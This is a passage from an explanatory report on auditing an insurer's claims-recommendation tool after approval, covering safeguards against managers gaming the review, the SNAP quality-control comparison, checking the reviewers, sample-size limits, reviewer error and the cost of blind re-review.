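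Several precautions make cheating harder, though a determined manager could probably still find a way. The insurer should not tie anybody's bonus to the catch rate or the error rate. The reviewers should record every file they drop and why, and replace it with another chosen at random. If the insurer changes what counts as a mistake, it should recalculate the baseline under the new definition. The tool's managers should not know in advance which claims the reviewers will draw.

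### Managers who mark their own work

SNAP also shows why it matters who does the checking. States could report their true error rates and risk a penalty, or explain errors away and perhaps earn a bonus. The USDA Office of Inspector General recommended considering a single review by the federal agency or a third party, but the two-level system remains. States review about 50,000 cases a year and the federal government re-checks about half, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. A July 2025 law raised the stakes by requiring states to pay large penalties based on their error rates, as Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) explains.

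The insurer's claims manager has a similar conflict of interest, having saved money by cutting the team. But managers know things that outsiders do not, such as why some claims take so long, and reviewers who exclude them may misread the files. The insurer can let managers explain the findings while keeping them away from the sample, the right answers and the verdict. Its internal auditors could draw the sample, and reviewers who report to someone other than the claims manager could decide the cases.

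Somebody should also check the reviewers. Scriven calls the evaluation of evaluations "meta-evaluation" and considers it essential to the discipline. An outside firm could re-decide 50 of the 500 claims, chosen at random and including some that the reviewers marked as correct, because checking only the reported mistakes would not reveal any that the reviewers had chosen to overlook. A small organisation without internal auditors could exchange reviewers with a similar one, if the law lets them share the files.

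### Small samples and fallible reviewers

A sample of 500 claims contains few wrong decisions, which makes a change in their rate hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.2% to 4.8%, the insurer would need about 2,350 claims in each review. The sample is even less informative about small groups of customers. If only 25 of the claims came from customers over 80, and the reviewers found no mistakes among them, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 11%.

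The insurer can reply that not every figure needs to be precise. The verdict depends on the scope count, which covers all claims, and the catch rate, which fell far enough for a small sample to detect. For the less certain results, the insurer can combine successive reviews if little has changed between them. It can also sample more heavily from the kinds of claim on which the tool is often wrong, then adjust the totals to match the normal mix. The same number of files would then contain more wrong recommendations, which would make the catch rate more precise. If a result is still uncertain, the insurer should state this in the board paper, as in the second row of the table.

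The reviewers' own mistakes are harder to deal with. A reviewer working alone who misjudged 2% of claims would get ten wrong in 500, more than the eight that separate the two results for final decisions. Using two independent reviewers reduces the problem, although both may misunderstand the rules in the same way. Reviewers may also have become stricter since approval, which would make it look as if the decisions had got worse. To test for this, the insurer could mix 50 unmarked claims from the approval sample into the new batch and see whether the reviewers still give the same answers. If the rules have changed since approval, reviewers should judge each claim by the rules that applied when the handler decided it.

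### The cost of blind re-review

If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on each of 500 claims, they need about 333 hours between them. At £30 an hour, that costs about £10,000, excluding the third reviewer's time. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. The review would also take the insurer's best handlers away from all other work for several weeks, and the department is already short of them.

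The expense is easy to defend for the claims tool. The best estimate is that weaker checking adds 2.4 percentage points to the share of wrong decisions, or about 200 wrong decisions a month on the approved types of claim. If each costs the insurer and its customers a combined £100, the loss is £20,000 a month, twice the cost of the re-review. The exact loss is uncertain, but the re-review is worth the money unless the loss is far smaller than this. It also keeps experienced handlers in practice.

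To cut the hours by nearly half, one reviewer could decide all 500 claims and a second could look only at those where the first disagreed with the tool or the handler. This would miss any mistake that the first reviewer, the tool and the handler all made. Skipping the re-review and relying on the override rate, which the software counts at no cost, would save even more. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about this "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to find. For a minor tool whose mistakes cost little and are easy to reverse, the override rate and an occasional review of 50 files may be enough.
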